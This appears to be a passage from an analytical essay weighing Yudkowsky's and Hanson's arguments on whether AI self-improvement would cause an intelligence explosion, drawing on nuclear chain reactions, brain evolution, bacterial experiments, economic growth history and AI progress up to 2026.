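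The growth equation suggests that the middle is wider than he thought. Over a thousandfold improvement, any B between −0.1 and 0.1 keeps the growth rate within a factor of two of its starting value. The table's lower forecast, 0.07, is in that range. Such growth would eventually become very slow or approach infinity, but software could reach its limits first.

### Chain reactions

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits each split causes. At a k of 0.9994, the reaction dies away. Fermi's team reached 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes.

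Yudkowsky (2013) adds in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the reaction stayed slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second, because each cycle would have been far shorter. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI could improve quickly because it can rewrite its code without waiting for new chip factories. Large training runs weaken that argument because they also cause a delay, though a shorter one.

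The more important limit of the comparison is that a chain reaction with a constant k above one grows exponentially, so B is zero. Self-improvement could therefore sustain itself without accelerating. To accelerate, it would also need cycles that get shorter or gains that get larger.

### Diminishing returns and the evolution of the brain

One objection is that each equal step in intelligence might take exponentially more effort than the last. Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that natural selection had applied roughly constant pressure to our ancestors, yet the later steps had not taken exponentially longer. On the dates he uses in 2013, evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*.

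*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* develops this reply. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, a more efficient brain should have evolved to be smaller and do the same work with less energy. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better design must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Yudkowsky also argues that if each increase in intelligence had brought much less benefit than the last, other species should have nearly caught up with us. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none is far more poisonous than all the others.

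He concedes that the selection pressure probably wasn't constant. As our ancestors did more with their brains, their success depended more on having better ones, so selection on brains probably intensified. Progress might then have stayed steady despite falling returns. His answer uses a standard result from genetics. In a population of N, a new mutation with a fitness advantage s has about a 2s chance of spreading to everyone, and if it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N) / s generations. With an advantage of 3% in a population of 100,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 768 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance is 0.6% and the time is nearly 7,700 generations. If the benefit of each mutation had fallen very far, evolution would almost have stopped.

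This is a good argument, but it limits how far the fitness benefits could have fallen, not how far the gains in intelligence could have. Yudkowsky accepts that the two can differ. If people prefer the cleverest available mate, a tiny mental advantage can greatly increase reproductive success.

In Lenski's experiment, mutations kept accumulating long after most of the gain in fitness had come. The bacteria have now had more than the 72,000 generations that hominins have had since *Homo erectus* appeared 1.8 million years ago, assuming 25 years per generation. Of these cases, the experiment comes closest to Yudkowsky's condition of constant pressure, yet improvement slowed dramatically. This doesn't refute his account of brains, because bacteria in an unchanging flask may run out of useful changes much sooner than hominins did. But it does show that constant pressure doesn't always produce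 accelerating improvement.

Yudkowsky expects engineers to face less difficulty than natural selection did, because they can plan ahead. For instance, evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because half-finished versions are useless. The evidence from industrial research is mixed. Chip density rose far faster than the number of chip researchers, but across the American economy, research effort rose 23-fold and growth still slowed.

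### Hanson's test against history

*Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (Hanson, 2008) draws predictions from the argument. If changes to the search matter most, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection itself and with human culture. Cells, sex, writing and science should have brought smaller jumps, and ordinary inventions even smaller ones.

Hanson found little sign of this. He listed five dramatic events in the early fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago, and counted perhaps two as changes to the search. The arrival of humans, farming and industry then raised growth rates by similar factors, but only humans were a new kind of optimiser. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and writing did little to improve crops. Hanson thought farming came from gradually accumulated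 knowledge about plants and animals, and industry from networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

He also concluded that an AI system able to change its own workings can't automatically identify which changes would help, so gaining that ability might not be a dramatic event.

Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought of farming. He then offered an explanation in which farming supported a hundred times as many people, surplus crops fed specialists and cities, and city dwellers invented writing. In *Observing Optimization* (November 2008), he argued that growth in population or output is a poor measure of how fast a search is working. For example, if wolves evolve to hunt 20% better but need 10% more food, and the supply of prey is fixed, there will be fewer wolves. He would rather measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, but he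 declined to predict what the fossil record should look like after sex evolved.

Hanson replied that if changes to the search have no visible connection with past increases in growth, we have little reason to expect the next such change to cause one. This is a serious objection, because the historical record can't support a theory that would fit any history. But Hanson's own test is weaker than it looks, because the size of the jump to farming depends on a few very uncertain population estimates, and fossils record changes in anatomy better than changes in the speed of adaptation.

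Barnett and colleagues' experiment on evolvability is a more direct test. In it, selection greatly improved the search, but mostly for one repeated problem. This supports both Yudkowsky's claim that changes to a search can have large effects and Hanson's warning that they need not transform everything.

### Extending the curve or explaining it

The argument over farming reflects a disagreement about method. In *Test Near, Apply Far* (December 2008), Hanson argued that because new abstractions are very easy to invent, we should first test them where we have plenty of evidence, then rely on those that pass when we forecast something remote and unfamiliar. He later repeated this in *Vet Abstractions* as his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

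Yudkowsky's strongest reply was to ask which ideas that someone could have tested before humans existed would have predicted the effects of human intelligence. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to predict them reasonably well. If AI is as new as human intelligence was, tested ideas may again fail to predict its effects, though this doesn't make an untested idea any more likely to be right.

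In 2013 Yudkowsky based his case on the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. American data had shown that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. That relationship held while the central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank tried to reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation, workers and employers began to expect it, and the relationship changed. Lucas concluded that forecasters need to understand the behaviour behind a trend to predict the effects of a new policy.

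Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to Moore's law, which describes what human engineers achieved at human speed. An engineer who thought a million times as fast would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Even allowing time for manufacturing and experiments, it would be strange if the next generation of chips still took exactly as long. That seems right, but it shows only that the old trend could break and gives no estimate of the new one.

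He also objects that people who forecast from past cases disagree about which cases to use. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, calls this "reference class tennis". Kurzweil used Moore's law, and Hanson used economic transitions. Another writer classed the intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had a success rate of zero. The cases in the table allow the same disagreement, because someone who chooses the bacteria will forecast near-stagnation, while someone who chooses world population before 1960 will forecast growth to infinity.

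Causal models have the same problem, since people disagree about those too. Yudkowsky admits this, but he thinks we can at least examine a proposed cause and check it against the evidence. Hanson would reply that such checks have to come before the forecast.

### Was the pressure constant?

Humans now apply far more optimisation pressure than they did in 10,000 BC. The individual brain may have stayed much the same, but about two thousand times as many people are alive, and a larger share of them search for ideas full-time.

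In Jones's simulation, more people and a larger share of resources for inventors account for most of the increase in new ideas since 25,000 BC. This result depends on the model, but it suggests that technology sped up mainly because the pressure rose, whereas Yudkowsky attributes the speedup mainly to one discovery leading to another.

Yudkowsky's later posts allow for this. *Life's Story Continues* (November 2008) explains the speed of a search by how good the nearby opportunities are, how many resources the search has and how efficiently it uses them. He guessed that evolution speeds up only with the logarithm of population size, and suggested a laboratory test. Lenski's hypermutators provide something close to that test. Their mutation rate was a hundred times higher, but their fitness gains were only about a quarter larger. That is consistent with a logarithm, although a higher mutation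 rate is not the same as a larger population.

The same rule probably doesn't apply to people, because inventions from different people can combine, while useful mutations in different bacteria compete until all but one disappear. Yudkowsky doubted that a hundred times as many farmers did a hundred times as much useful thinking. He was probably right about the centuries before writing, but the relationship between population and invention could still fall anywhere in the wide range between a logarithmic rule and Kremer's assumption of direct proportion.

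### Did economies already have the loop?

Kremer's model of population and invention is an equation of the form dy/dt = f(y). Coefficient Giving's 2021 report on explosive growth describes a more general feedback, in which labour, capital and technology could all accumulate as output grew. This lasted for ten thousand years, until smaller families meant that more output no longer led to more labour.

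Yudkowsky therefore draws too sharp a contrast between a past without a feedback loop and a future with one. But this history partly supports him, because growth accelerated while output fed back into the search and stopped accelerating when an important part of that loop failed. AI could repair that part if it can replace researchers.

Yudkowsky's best response to the economic comparison is that the old loop produced more minds but not better ones. He ranks larger or faster minds above a greater number of minds, and better-designed minds above both. He argues that no number of chimpanzees could do a human scientist's work. Hanson's main scenario was an economy of emulations, which are computer copies of human brains. He expected this economy to double every month to every year, but it adds workers of the same quality. When Yudkowsky objected that the scenario omitted better minds, Hanson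 answered that any useful model leaves out important factors, and that omitting one doesn't mean treating it as negligible.

Measurements up to 2026 don't settle how strongly better minds speed up further progress. AI systems have improved greatly, and METR found that they had probably sped up research at Anthropic. But the best models have kept improving at a roughly constant rate, even though spending has grown fast. This is mild evidence against very strong feedback from the quality of minds. People still directed the research during this period, though, so we can't infer from it what systems that could replace them would do.

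### How the forecasts have done

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (December 2008), Yudkowsky listed some outcomes that his analysis allowed and some that it ruled out. He thought it possible but unlikely that programmers would push AI smoothly upwards, perhaps as far as average human ability, with systems that did many tasks well but couldn't redesign themselves. He said this outcome would count against him to some degree. AI development so far looks more like this than like a sudden explosion. He also made a clear prediction about events that have not happened yet, ruling out systems that pass the level of a very intelligent human and still keep improving smoothly, without an explosion.

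Hanson disputed in particular whether an explosion would be local. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he doubts, in which a small team with tiny resources by global standards finds one big innovation and quickly pulls ahead. The leading developers are now very large companies, and their spending is a significant share of American output. Their progress has also come from many improvements in chips, data and training methods. All this is closer to Hanson's view, defended in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that most innovation comes in many small steps.

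But in that conversation he also estimated that AI was at least a century away. Anthropic now reports that its AI leads about a quarter of its research and development work, which makes a century look much too long. Past growth was evidently a better guide to how gradually AI would arrive than to when.

### The loop carries over, but the exponent doesn't

In all eight cases, when output feeds a search for improvements, growth accelerates if the extra effort outweighs the extra difficulty of improving further. This is arithmetic, so it holds however much bacteria, inventors and AI systems differ in other ways, and we can ask whether each meets the condition.

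Returns to research effort have to be estimated separately for each field, because AI software may be harder or easier to improve than farms or transistors. The estimates for the American economy would rule out a software intelligence explosion if they applied to AI software, while those for computer chips would make one look almost certain.

Standard economic theory doesn't narrow the possibilities much. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* reports that ordinary growth models allow AI to lower the growth rate, raise it permanently, make it rise without limit, or even produce infinite output by a finite date. The result depends on details such as whether AI can replace people in every task.

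Past cases are more useful as a guide to how a feedback loop can fail. Von Foerster's equation fitted centuries of population data but left out the effect of income on family size, which ended the pattern. For AI, the missing factor could be computing power for experiments, judgment that only people can supply, or a minimum time for training. We can't tell from the population record which of these will matter, but the record is a good reason to examine each part of the loop separately, even when a curve fits the past very well.

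In a 2013 report, Yudkowsky similarly listed processes whose returns to effort differ widely, including chess programs, chips, science and brain evolution, and concluded that we shouldn't expect one grand law of growth. He proposed looking for a causal model that would explain all these processes, and presented this as an open problem.

### How few transitions there have been

Hanson's forecast for the next growth mode is based on two past jumps, which made output grow about 250 and 140 times as fast. Two jumps are too few for a precise forecast. If the sizes of such jumps vary at random around a typical value on a logarithmic scale, the standard 80% prediction interval for the next mode's doubling time is about three days to two months. The 95% interval is half an hour to 20 years, which includes growth slower than today's. Both intervals also assume that there will be another jump of the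 same kind.

Yudkowsky has even fewer cases. Only one species on Earth has developed human-level intelligence, and he acknowledges in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that this is a sample of one. The sample is also biased, because nobody is around to study the fossils on planets where brain evolution stalled. We would find a successful history behind us even if success were extremely rare. He also wants to predict the emergence of a search that can redesign all of its own workings, and there is no past example of one.

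AI development can supply more cases. Developers finish a new round of post-training every few months, so a few years of published records on effort, gains and cycle times would cover more cycles than there have been transitions in economic history. These records would come from one technology and a short period, but researchers could use them to measure the feedback directly. Using them would also meet Hanson's requirement that people test their ideas where evidence is plentiful.
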